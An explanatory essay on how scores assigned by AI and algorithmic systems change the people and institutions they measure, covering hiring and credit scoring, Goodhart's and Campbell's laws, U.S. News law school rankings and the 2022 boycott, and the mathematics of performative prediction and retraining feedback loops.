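# How Scores Assigned by AI Systems Reshape the Populations They Score

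## What a score is and how it can change the people it measures

A score is a number or rank that a system assigns to a person or organisation and that others use to make decisions about them. Lenders score applicants for their risk of default, employers score CVs and interview answers, and schools, benefit agencies and delivery platforms also use scores. Many of these scores once came from a human judge or a printed formula, but they increasingly come from machine-learning models, which derive a formula from past cases.

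People can change their behavior in response to a score. An applicant who learns that lenders look at card balances may pay one off or hide one. Being refused a loan also changes what an applicant can do next. Both the response and the refusal end up in the records used to build the next model, so a score can alter the population it describes, sometimes enough that the old description is no longer accurate.

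### How common AI scoring is

Surveys of AI use in hiring give very different figures, mostly because they ask different questions. In a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, 39% of HR professionals said their HR function uses AI, rising to 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.) AI in recruiting covers more than scoring. A later summary (SHRM, 2026) lists writing job adverts among the common uses, along with screening CVs and matching candidates to jobs.

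In a poll of 1,000 American hiring managers, reported by Bramwell in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 79% said their company uses AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% reported using it to screen or rank applicants. The pollster, Resume Genius, sells CV-writing tools, so the 79% figure deserves some suspicion. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite earlier work that found over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, which presumably include simple filters. The best guess seems to be that up to about a third of American organisations let AI score or rank applicants. The share of applicants who are scored this way is probably larger, since big employers use AI more and receive more applications.

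Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has described how employers score job applicants but has not measured how common the practice is. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers mostly score people before any human contact, and mostly for graduate jobs or jobs with very many applicants. They score CVs, psychometric games and transcripts of interviews. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) adds that 70% of employers in an Institute of Student Employers survey expect to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years, but this forecast is little evidence of present use.

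Scoring has a longer history in lending. Researchers have used accounting ratios to predict corporate default since 1968, according to *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024). *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) lists consumer credit among the things that scoring algorithms already allocate.

### One score from start to finish

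When a lender uses a default score, its goal is to make loans that earn at least as much as a safe bond. Its target, what it wants to know, is whether the applicant will repay. Nobody can observe that in advance, and even later the lender records something narrower, such as whether the borrower fell ninety days behind within two years. This record is the proxy, which the lender predicts in place of the target.

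Next comes the model. In Gamba and Hennesy's stripped-down version, the lender has records of past borrowers, each with one fact *x* (for a company, it might be the value of its assets relative to its debt) and a note of whether the borrower repaid. From these the lender estimates two numbers, *a* and *b*, such that

probability of repayment = F(*a* + *bx*),

where F is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity *a* + *bx* is the credit score. The past borrowers never faced the model, so they had no reason to dress up *x*.

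The score then has to become a decision. Here the lender refuses nobody and sets each interest rate *i* so that it expects to earn the risk-free rate *r*:

1 + *r* = *p*(1 + *i*) + (1 − *p*)*l*,

where *p* is the predicted probability of repayment and *l* is the part of each dollar that the lender recovers after a default. Suppose the risk-free rate is 5% and the lender recovers 40 cents (both numbers are invented). An applicant with a *p* of 0.95 then pays about 8.4%, and applicants at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 pay about 12.2%, 16.5% and 21.3%. A real lender would usually add a cut-off and refuse everyone below some value of *p*.

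New applicants know the model and can respond by reporting a higher *x*, at some cost to themselves. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 saves 4.8 points of interest, while moving from 0.90 to 0.95 saves only 3.8, so weaker borrowers have more to gain from inflating their figures. Gamba and Hennesy prove a general version of this for the standard curves. The lender then collects new data, which pair real defaults with inflated values of *x*, and refits the model. If *x* predicted repayment in the first place (*b* above zero), the new *a* and *b* differ from the old ones.

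A hiring score can go through the same steps with a much looser proxy. The vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, asked applicants to play online games from which it inferred traits such as risk-taking and planning ability. The employer wants good employees, but the model predicts whether an applicant resembles a group of at least 50 people who already hold the job, rather than random profiles from the vendor's database. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the 41.8% of applications that fall below the 0.5 cut-off are labelled "do not recommend". The employer still formally decides, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and hiring managers are unlikely to look at the bottom group again. The ICO similarly worries that some employers in Britain may regard a tool as decision support when its output in practice decides the outcome.

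### How the population changes

People may change what they do or what they show. If a borrower pays off a card, the score rises because the quality it is meant to measure has risen, which is improvement. Shifting the debt into a relative's name is gaming, because it raises the score without changing that quality.

Decisions based on scores also change the lives of people who do nothing in response. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes the loan harder to repay. Such a score is self-fulfilling because it helps cause the outcome it predicts. A score can also help prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a hospital flags a patient as likely to return and arranges follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

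Meanwhile, the scorer's records become lopsided. A lender, for example, learns whether approved applicants repay but not whether refused applicants would have. Fybish and Susnjak note that in extreme cases, whole groups can vanish from the training data. It is a separate mathematical question whether repeated retraining on such data ever settles at a stable point, where the model fits the population that its own use has produced.

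Scores also change institutions, often making them more alike. American law schools ranked by the same magazine came to focus on the same few statistics, and employers that buy screening from the same vendor can end up making similar judgements about whom to interview.

### Reactivity

In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell called a measure reactive when it changes the phenomenon under study. He was concerned with experiments. If a questionnaire about prejudice makes people think about their prejudice, a later change in their answers may be due as much to the questionnaire as to the treatment.

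The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes increasingly strong evidence that interviews and questionnaires affect people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. It calls the evidence compelling for emotional reactions to questions about an illness that matters to the person answering. Such questionnaires usually have no consequences for the people who answer them, but a score does, which gives people a reason to respond beyond the awareness of being measured.

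Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour that comes from being measured, observed or evaluated. It is only part of how scores change people, because the decisions based on scores also have effects. A 21% interest rate can push a borrower into default, for example, without the borrower reacting to being measured.

### Calibration and separation

Whether any of this has made a score worse can be judged by two separate standards, calibration and separation. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, 12% of the people with a predicted risk of 12% will have the outcome. Separation is how well the score ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. Suppose three models score the same ten borrowers, three of whom default.

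| Model | Predicted risk of default | Actual defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all ten | 3 of 10 | 0.50 |
| B | 20% for three people, 10% for seven | 3 of 3, and 0 of 7 | 1.00 |
| C | 40% for five people, 20% for five | 2 of 5, and 1 of 5 | 0.62 |

The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of separation. Pairing each of the three defaulters with each of the seven others makes 21 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the defaulter has the higher predicted risk, with ties counted as half. Under Model C, the defaulter has the higher risk in 8 pairs and the risks are tied in 10, so the AUC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62.

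Model A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender choose between applicants. Model B ranks everyone correctly, but a lender who trusted its numbers would expect 1.3 defaults and get three. Which failure matters more depends on the use. A lender setting an interest rate needs calibration, whereas an employer with a fixed number of interview slots mainly needs the ranking.

Neither standard shows what caused the outcome. Suppose that at equal interest rates only one person in each of model C's two groups would have defaulted, and that the extra default in the 40% group happened because the lender charged that group more. At equal rates the score would have had an AUC of 0.50 and been badly calibrated for the 40% group, so it looked respectable on both standards only because of the lender's pricing.

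### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks in the early 1970s had looked for monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and adopted them as targets, and the relationships broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the more familiar wording in 1997, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

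Goodhart's own version concerns real correlations that hold only as long as nobody tries to use them for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway.

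Hennessy and Goodhart work out how far a score's predictions go wrong when people inflate the facts they report. In a simple case, a model adds *β* to a person's predicted outcome for each unit of some reported fact, and inflating the fact by *m* units costs the person *cm*²/2. The person's net gain, *βm* − *cm*²/2, is largest at *m* = *β*/*c*, which makes the prediction too high by *β*²/*c*. A statistician who foresees this can correct the predictions by subtracting *β*²/*c* from each one. Yet everyone still bears the cost of inflating, *β*²/(2*c*), because anyone who stopped would get a prediction that is too low.

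So when everyone inflates their score by the same amount, the scores are less well calibrated but still separate people correctly. Subtracting that amount fixes the calibration, though the effort spent on inflating is still wasted. When only some people inflate their scores, the ranking changes and no uniform correction can restore it. Goodhart's law is therefore less absolute than it sounds. Steele points to a related argument by the economist Robert Lucas, that a forecast can still hold after a change of policy if it accounts for how people will react. In practice, it is difficult to know how hard it is for each person to inflate their score, because this varies and people have no reason to reveal it.

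Goodhart's law warns people who rely on a statistic, but Campbell's law, which Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, also covers the effects on everyone else. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's examples included police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves. Officers could raise the rate by failing to record complaints, which makes it inaccurate. They could also distort the justice process by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some the burglar never committed.

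### How AI scores differ from published rankings

Both laws are older than today's machine-learning scores, and much of the best evidence on reactivity concerns published rankings of organisations. A dean who disliked a law school's rank could look up the formula, but an AI score may have no formula that anyone can usefully state. The pymetrics models used many features of how a person played 12 or 16 games. Even recruiters may know little about how a score is produced. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026, and neither platform explained much about how it scored a CV. The testers sent identical CVs to identical job listings and got different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Generic CVs written by ChatGPT scored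 higher than human-written ones, although they left out the names of employers and universities. Two products are a small sample, and credit is a partial exception. Gamba and Hennesy quote the scoring company Fair Isaac as saying that regulated markets strongly require lenders to be able to explain each variable's effect.

AI systems also score individuals, and each additional score costs very little. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places and asks every eligible applicant to take an assessment. Few firms would pay people to judge that many applicants. A magazine ranking typically appears once a year, but a model can issue a new score with every application, and its owner can retrain it at any time.

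The vendor pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. Its clients included 156 employers, and 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one company, so a single session of games could affect a person's applications to several employers for most of a year.

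## How law school rankings changed law schools

Law schools are the best-documented case of a score changing what it measures. The American magazine U.S. News & World Report first ranked them in 1987 and has done so every year since 1990. It combines several kinds of data into one score for each school and orders the schools by it.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects of the rankings in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), using 136 interviews, mostly with law school administrators and professors. At the time, 40% of a school's score came from its reputation, which U.S. News measured by surveying academics, lawyers and judges. Another 25% came from admissions selectivity, 20% from placement (whether graduates found jobs and passed the bar exam) and 15% from faculty resources, including spending per student. Within selectivity, the median score on the LSAT,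 the usual admission test, or the GRE made up 12.5% of the total score, median undergraduate grades 10%, and the acceptance rate 2.5%, according to Frye and Ryan's *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (2025).

*Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster 2006) points out that most rankings of professional schools cover only the top 25 or 50. U.S. News puts every accredited law school on one scale and dominates the field, so researchers could interview people at small regional schools and famous ones about the same ranking. The magazine also has no legal power over the schools, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the score from the effect of regulation. However, ranking every accredited school leaves no unranked ones for comparison. Interviews also depend on memory, and deans who have cut aid for poor students have a motive to blame the magazine.

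### Four ways a rank can come true

Espeland and Sauder found four ways a school's rank could help create the differences it shows. The most direct is through applicants' choices. They describe two schools that competed for the same applicants. Students with offers from both tended to choose whichever ranked higher that year, even when the gap was tiny. The higher-ranked school then enrolled students with better test scores and grades, which counted towards its next rank.

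Past rankings can also affect later ones through reputation surveys. U.S. News asks people to rate nearly 200 schools, and hardly anyone knows more than a few of them well. Someone who has never visited a school but remembers that it ranked 90th last year can base their rating on that. The magazine then counts the rating as new evidence about the school.

University budgets can work the same way. Presidents and provosts use the rank to judge how a law school is doing, and a school that rises, or has a plausible plan to rise, can ask for more money. Extra spending counted directly toward the faculty resources part of the old score.

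Lastly, schools conform to the ranking criteria. Suppose a school exists to train lawyers for a poor region and admits promising people with modest test scores. The ranking penalises it for pursuing that mission. If the school gives in and recruits high scorers from elsewhere, its rank will rise and it will become more like the schools the formula rewards.

Some simple arithmetic helps to show how strong these effects would have to be. Let *d* be the gap between A and B that would exist without a ranking. Suppose a fraction *ρ* of each year's published gap, *g*, comes back in the next year's data through students, surveys and budgets. Then

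*g*(next year) = *d* + *ρg*(this year).

The gap settles at *d*/(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is 0.5 (an invented figure), a real difference of 2 points doubles to 4. If the schools are equally good and A leads by 4 points after one lucky year, its lead shrinks to 2 points, then 1, then half a point. Feedback of this strength prolongs a lucky lead, but the lead would become permanent only if *ρ* reached 1 or people treated some cut-off in the ranking as a real boundary.

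Law schools did have such a boundary. Applicants and employers spoke of the "T14", the 14 schools that held the top 14 places in 1990 and, with three tiny exceptions, kept them until 2022, according to Stuart Benjamin of Duke, writing on TaxProf Blog. Strong feedback could explain this stability, but so could those 14 schools having been better or more famous to begin with.

### Commensuration

The four routes explain how a rank reinforces itself, but not why so many people started to think about law schools in terms of rank. Espeland and Sauder attribute this to commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale. For example, a library, a professor's standing and a graduate's first job have little in common, but a weighted sum combines them into one score.

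Adding up a law school's measures into one score leaves out anything the formula doesn't count, such as a legal clinic for tenants or close ties to local courts. It also puts schools that had barely thought of each other as rivals next to each other on a list. The result is easy to use, because a trustee who knows nothing about legal education can see that the school has dropped from 32nd to 38th and ask the dean why.

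A common scale also makes small differences look more important than they are. In April 2026, Yale lost first place for the first time, to Stanford. Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) attributes the change partly to employment. Of Stanford's 199 graduates, 98.4% had full-time, long-term jobs or were in further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's 215. That left about three Stanford graduates and about eight Yale graduates in neither group. Stanford also benefited from a rule that gives extra credit for passing the bar in states where more people fail, such as California. Few applicants would choose between the two schools based on either factor if they saw the figures separately.

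### What schools did differently

Espeland and Sauder sort the effects on schools into three groups: schools moved money, redefined jobs and manipulated numbers.

Schools spent much of the money on merit scholarships to attract applicants with high test scores. Some also mailed glossy brochures to academics at other schools, who would soon fill in the reputation survey. A merit scholarship can raise one school's median test score without improving legal education as a whole. If school A attracts a high scorer who would have gone to school B, A's figures improve and B's get worse, but the number of high scorers in the country stays the same.

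The shift from need-based to merit-based aid seems to have lasted. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (2022), Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, wrote that only Harvard and Yale still gave aid entirely on the basis of need. An article from LSAC, the body that runs the LSAT, calls need-based aid at law schools "nearly nonexistent" and says the shift was largely driven by the wish to raise average scores and grades. The ranking was not the only cause, because easy access to federal loans also made need-based grants seem less necessary.

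The rankings also changed how admissions officers chose students. Because U.S. News used medians, a school with 200 new students could reach its target LSAT score by enrolling 101 people at or above it. An applicant one point below the target then helped the median no more than one ten points below, whatever else was in their file. Grades worked in a similar way. The law professor Jeffrey Stake, in *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation*, writes that the rankings led schools to pay more attention to applicants' grades and less to the colleges that had awarded them. A high average from an undemanding college could help the median more than a slightly lower one from a demanding college.

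Careers staff spent time chasing graduates who had not reported whether they had a job, because missing answers lowered the school's placement figure. This left them less time to help students find work.

Some schools gamed the numbers. In interviews, Espeland and Sauder heard of schools that moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time. Others encouraged applications from people they would almost certainly reject, to look more selective. Schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs around the date of the employment count, and asked professors to take leave in spring because U.S. News counted faculty in autumn. The interviews are good evidence that such practices existed, but much weaker evidence of how common they were.

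### Do the admissions figures agree?

Sauder and Lancaster tested the interviewees' accounts against data on American law schools from 1996 to 2003. They examined where students applied, whether they accepted offers, and whom the schools admitted. Rank had statistically significant effects on the decisions of both students and schools. For some schools, those effects changed the student body enough to influence the next rank, so small and partly random differences grew. Sauder and Lancaster followed the same schools over several years, so their evidence is stronger than a dean's recollection. Other changes at a school could still have affected both its rank and its applicants, so these data are less suited to testing cause than credit records are.

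The evidence on reputation is more divided. In *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, Stake and Alexeev report what Stake had earlier called an "echo effect", in which the ranking U.S. News publishes in spring influences the data it gathers for the following year. They also find that applicants respond to the ranking. Richard Schmalbeck's earlier study, *The Durability of Law School Reputation* (1998), found instead that schools' reputations stayed very stable during the ranking's early years, with little sign that changes in overall rank affected them.

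Both could be right. Schmalbeck had only a few years of data, and opinions about famous institutions change slowly. When rank and reputation both stay constant, reputation scores that merely echo the rankings look the same as scores from an accurate survey. Telling them apart requires schools whose rank changed for a reason other than reputation, such as a new formula.

The hierarchy among law schools is certainly older than U.S. News. The National Law Journal (2013) describes an article by three law professors that traces a fairly rigid order back to at least 1914, when the Austrian scholar Joseph Redlich sorted American law schools into two classes and dismissed the lower one as having no scientific significance. U.S. News probably sharpened this order and made it visible.

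Frye and Ryan present the most serious recent challenge to the idea that applicants follow U.S. News. They ranked schools by the test scores and grades of the students who enrolled, on the theory that applicants prefer the schools that attract stronger students. They then compared each year's change in U.S. News rank with the next year's change in their own ranking. If applicants follow U.S. News, a school that rises should enrol a stronger class the year after. In seven successive comparisons, beginning with the change in rank from 2014 to 2015, the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.09, close to zero. Frye and Ryan conclude that applicants have largely stopped caring about U.S. News rankings.

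That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. Suppose a school happens to enrol an unusually strong class. Its U.S. News rank rises, because the formula counts test scores and grades, and then the next class is ordinary again. That produces a negative correlation and could hide a real response by applicants. Frye and Ryan say that effects may take longer than a year, and that ranks moved little under the old formula unless U.S. News changed it. Their earlier work also found that students' choices broadly matched the U.S. News order. Applicants may well ignore a move from 41st to 38th while still preferring the 20th school to the 60th. The ranking also plausibly mattered more in the years that Sauder and Lancaster studied, when applicants had fewer other sources of information.

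### Why schools could not shield themselves

Organisations often meet outside demands formally without changing how they work, which sociologists call decoupling. A law school might write a long report for its accreditor without changing how anyone teaches. Many deans thought the U.S. News ranking was a poor measure of quality, so they had good reason to treat it the same way. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland ask why law schools changed in response to the ranking instead.

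One explanation for the rankings' influence draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of discipline, in which constant observation and comparison with a norm lead people to police themselves. An accreditor visits occasionally and sees what the school prepares, while applicants, alumni and trustees can check the rank every year without visiting. The ranking also compares every school with the same norm, so a school with an unusual mission looks like a weak version of Yale.

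People inside the schools then came to care about the ranking themselves. Even staff who considered it nonsense dreaded a fall and enjoyed a rise. Schools that rose advertised it, which made the ranking harder to dismiss the next year. Some of this persists. Kaplan's *Most Law School Admissions Officers Continue to Question the Rankings' Prestige* (2026) quotes the company's head of pre-law programmes on admissions officers who joke about staying up past midnight for the release.

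The lack of a strong competitor to the dominant ranking made its effects on law schools worse. Several publications rank business schools, using different methods, and *Strength in Numbers?* (Sauder and Espeland, 2006) argues that this gives those schools some protection, since a dean can cite the most favorable ranking. Law schools were judged mainly by one formula, so they had more reason to imitate each other, an example of institutional isomorphism.

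### The boycott and the new formula

On 16 November 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would stop sending data to U.S. News. Its dean, Heather Gerken, argued that the ranking formula effectively counted graduates as unemployed if they were on school-funded public interest fellowships or taking further degrees. The formula's measure of student debt left out loan forgiveness programmes and could reward schools for admitting people rich enough not to borrow. By then, median test scores and grades made up 20% of a school's overall score, which Gerken said pushed schools to overlook promising applicants who could not afford test preparation.

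These complaints match what Espeland and Sauder had heard about fifteen years earlier, but they came from Yale, which had the least to lose because it had ranked first every year. Harvard, Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford soon followed, according to IAALS's *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings* (2022). By early December, 16 of the other 195 ranked schools had joined, and the total later passed 60. U.S. News defended itself in a newspaper advertisement as a source of reliable information for students facing rising tuition. Its executive chairman also suggested that top schools wanted to be free to admit people with lower scores if the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action, according to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*.

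The magazine nonetheless conceded much of the substance of the schools' criticism. After talking to more than 100 deans and other representatives, it wrote to the schools on 2 January 2023, less than seven weeks after Yale's announcement. According to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*, it promised to give less weight to reputation, more weight to jobs and bar results, and full credit for long-term fellowships that meet certain conditions. The new formula is still in use with small changes, and Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) lists its current weights.

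| Part of the score | When Espeland and Sauder did their study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar exam | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

U.S. News also dropped spending per student, which schools could easily manipulate because they did not report it to the American Bar Association. The boycott changed what the ranking measures, but schools still cannot opt out, because U.S. News no longer needs their cooperation to rank them. Kaplan surveyed admissions officers at 82 of the 197 accredited schools in July and August 2025. Of those surveyed, 58% thought the rankings had lost some prestige over the past couple of years, but only 9% said their school was considering quitting.

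Ranks now change much more from year to year. Reputation hardly changes in that time, but a few graduates without jobs can shift a school's employment rate. Several schools moved more than 15 places in a single year, which Tobin (2024) complained about in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*. Their teaching can hardly have changed that fast. Benjamin treats the rankings from 2023 to 2026 as a separate regime in which the old T14 is no longer a stable group. This volatility could weaken the feedback if applicants learn to discount a rank that may change next year. Frye and Ryan's data end too early to test this.

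Schools seem to have less reason to chase medians. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, predicted on the blog Excess of Democracy (2023) that the strategy would help schools much less under the new formula. A surge in applications then provided a rough test, since schools could respond by cutting scholarships, taking more students, raising their medians or strengthening the lower part of the class. Muller's analysis in TaxProf Blog's *Impact of the Law School Applicant Surge on Discount Rates, Class Sizes* (2026) finds no common strategy. Enrolment grew by about 7.5%. Scholarship awards rose, but apparently no faster than inflation. Most schools' median LSAT results improved by only one or two percentage points on the national scale, while results at the 25th percentile of the class, which U.S. News does not count, generally rose faster.

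Muller attributes this to schools' attention to employment and bar results, which now make up 58% of the score. Students near the bottom of the class are the most likely to fail the bar, so a school that admits fewer weak students may be responding to the new ranking just as it once responded to the old one. Unlike a school's median LSAT score, though, passing the bar matters to the student. Part of the gap may also arise because a school whose median is already near the top of the national scale has little room to raise it. There is little sign so far that money is returning to poorer students. LSAC describes schools as only beginning to discuss it, partly because of changes to federal loans.

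### What carries over to scores of individuals

Commensuration, the turning of unlike qualities into one number, works almost the same way in hiring scores as in law school rankings. A cut-off like the one at pymetrics magnifies small differences much as a rank does. Earlier scores could also influence later ones, as earlier rankings did, because decisions based on one score affect the records used to produce the next. Recruiters' work may change as admissions officers' work did, if filling the shortlist with the highest-scoring candidates becomes normal practice.

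Other parts of the case depend on law schools being organisations. A school stays in the ranking for decades, so advantages in money and reputation can build up, and it has staff who can study the formula. A job applicant may meet a given score only once or twice. If the model is opaque, applicants also have to guess at some of its criteria, and may change things that have no effect on the score. One law school can rise in the ranking only if another falls. The same is true of candidates competing for a fixed number of interviews, but a whole population of borrowers can become safer at the same time.

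Individuals are also in a much weaker position to object than law schools were. Law schools could see every rival's rank, and U.S. News was willing to consult their deans. An applicant who refuses to play a vendor's assessment games usually loses the chance at that job, and the other people with low scores are strangers who may not know that a model scored them.

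## How a score changes the data it learns from

A lender or employer that retrains a model on its own records can set off a feedback loop like the one between a law school's rank and its students' test scores. Its decisions affect both what happens to people and which outcomes it observes. Both effects distort the training data, but in different ways, and they need different remedies.

### A lender that keeps retraining

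Imagine a lender whose model is so crude that it predicts a single default rate, *θ* (theta), for all borrowers. A higher prediction leads the lender to set harsher terms, and harsher terms make loans harder to repay. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that

true default rate = 0.09 + 0.25*θ*.

Even on the most lenient terms, 9% of borrowers would default, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds a quarter of a point to the true default rate. The lender sees only how many borrowers default, not this formula, and after each round of loans it retrains the model to predict the rate it has just seen.

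| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9% | 9 points |
| 2 | 9% | 11.25% | 2.25 points |
| 3 | 11.25% | 11.81% | 0.56 points |
| 4 | 11.81% | 11.95% | 0.14 points |
| Long run | 12% | 12% | none |

The gap between the model's predictions and the outcomes shrinks every round until the model is perfectly calibrated. Over the same period, defaults rise from 9% to 12%, so a quarter of the final defaults happen only because of the lender's terms. Checking only the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem, and someone who noticed the extra defaults might well blame the economy and conclude that the model had adjusted well to it.

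### The distribution map, the stable point and the optimum

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this kind of process. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it is also apologising.

In the general theory, *θ* stands for all the numbers that define a model, and there may be thousands of them. The distribution map, D(*θ*), gives the population of people and outcomes that results when the scorer uses model *θ*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this population is the same whichever model the scorer uses. For the lender, D(*θ*) is a population in which a share 0.09 + 0.25*θ* of borrowers default.

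To compare models, the theory needs a loss, which is a penalty for each wrong prediction. A common choice is squared error, (*y* − *θ*)², where *y* is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the population that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over people *z* drawn from D(*θ*),

where ℓ is the loss and *z* is one person's facts and outcome. The model *θ* appears twice because it both makes the predictions and shapes the people.

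A stable point is a model that produces a population on which no other model does better. Retraining it on new records from that population returns the same model, as with the lender's 12%. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the population that model would produce.

These can be different models. If a share *p* of borrowers default, the average squared error is *p* − 2*pθ* + *θ*². Putting in *p* = 0.09 + 0.25*θ* gives

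PR(*θ*) = 0.09 + 0.07*θ* + 0.5*θ*².

The loss grows as *θ* rises from zero, so the optimum is *θ* = 0, with a loss of 0.09. At the stable point the loss is 0.1056. The lender started at the optimum, and retraining moved it away. Among borrowers who got the gentlest terms, a prediction of 9% has a lower loss, 0.0819, but this improvement disappears once the lender acts on the prediction and the borrowers change.

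"Optimum" is a slightly misleading word here. A model that predicts no defaults when 9% of borrowers default is badly calibrated, and a lender who used it to price loans would lose money. It has the lowest squared error because rare defaults are easier to predict than common ones, and squared error doesn't measure borrowers' welfare.

In other cases the optimum is worse for some people than the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be restated with two equal-sized groups of borrowers. Suppose that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would default if the lender predicted 50% for everyone. If the lender instead predicts 50% + *θ* for the first group and 50% − *θ* for the second, the first group's true default rate rises by *θ*/4 and the second's falls by *θ*/4.

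| Model | Predictions for the two groups | Actual default rates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 0.250 |
| Stable point | 63.3% and 36.7% | 63.3% and 36.7% | 0.232 |
| Performative optimum | 70% and 30% | 65% and 35% | 0.230 |

The optimal scores exaggerate the difference between the groups because this makes their outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. A scorer who wants fewer defaults has to include that goal in the loss, which is a choice about where to steer people that can't be derived mathematically.

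### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The sensitivity, *ε* (epsilon), limits how far the population can move when the model changes. The "earth mover's distance" measures that movement as the least work needed to turn one population into the other, counting how many people have to move and how far. If the lender raises *θ* by 10 points, 2.5% of borrowers switch from repaying to defaulting, so *ε* is 0.25.

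The other two symbols describe the loss. The strong convexity, *γ* (gamma), is the loss's minimum upward curvature around its lowest point. When *γ* is large, a small change in the data cannot move the best model far. The smoothness, *β* (beta), limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For squared error, both are 2 in the lender's case, so the ratio is 1 and an *ε* of 0.25 is well below it.

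Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For the lender this factor is a quarter, so predictions that start 12 points away are 3, 0.75 and 0.19 points away after the first three retrainings. The theory also limits the distance between a stable point and an optimum to 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when a person's data change by one unit. For the lender this limit is 25 percentage points. The true distance is 12, so the guarantee holds, but 25 points is a wide margin for a default rate.

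If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose every driver avoids a road when an app predicts at least a 50% chance of a jam, and takes it otherwise. If the app predicts a jam, the road is empty. If the app is then retrained on the empty road and predicts no jam, every driver takes the road and it jams. The predicted chance of a jam alternates between 100% and 0% forever, because a tiny change in the prediction, from just under 50% to 50%, changes every driver's behaviour.

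Milder versions of this settle. Suppose a hospital gives more follow-up care to patients with higher predicted risk *θ*, so that the true readmission rate is 0.30 − 0.5*θ* (again made-up numbers). Starting from zero, successive retrainings predict 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.8%, eventually approaching 20%. That figure is accurate for patients who get the care it triggers, but without that care 30% of them would return. Fybish and Susnjak warn about this kind of underestimate, which could lead a hospital to cut the programme that keeps its readmissions low.

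The guarantee above assumes that the scorer sees the whole population. When the scorer has a limited number of records, Perdomo and colleagues' version for full retraining requires *ε* to be below half of *γ*/*β*, and the model ends up near the stable point rather than exactly on it. The number of records required in each round also grows exponentially with the number of facts recorded about each person, so a real credit model with dozens of variables has far too few records to meet the requirement.

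### Perfect calibration is always possible

People worried about self-defeating forecasts long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast could influence an outcome and still be right on average, but did not show how to find one.

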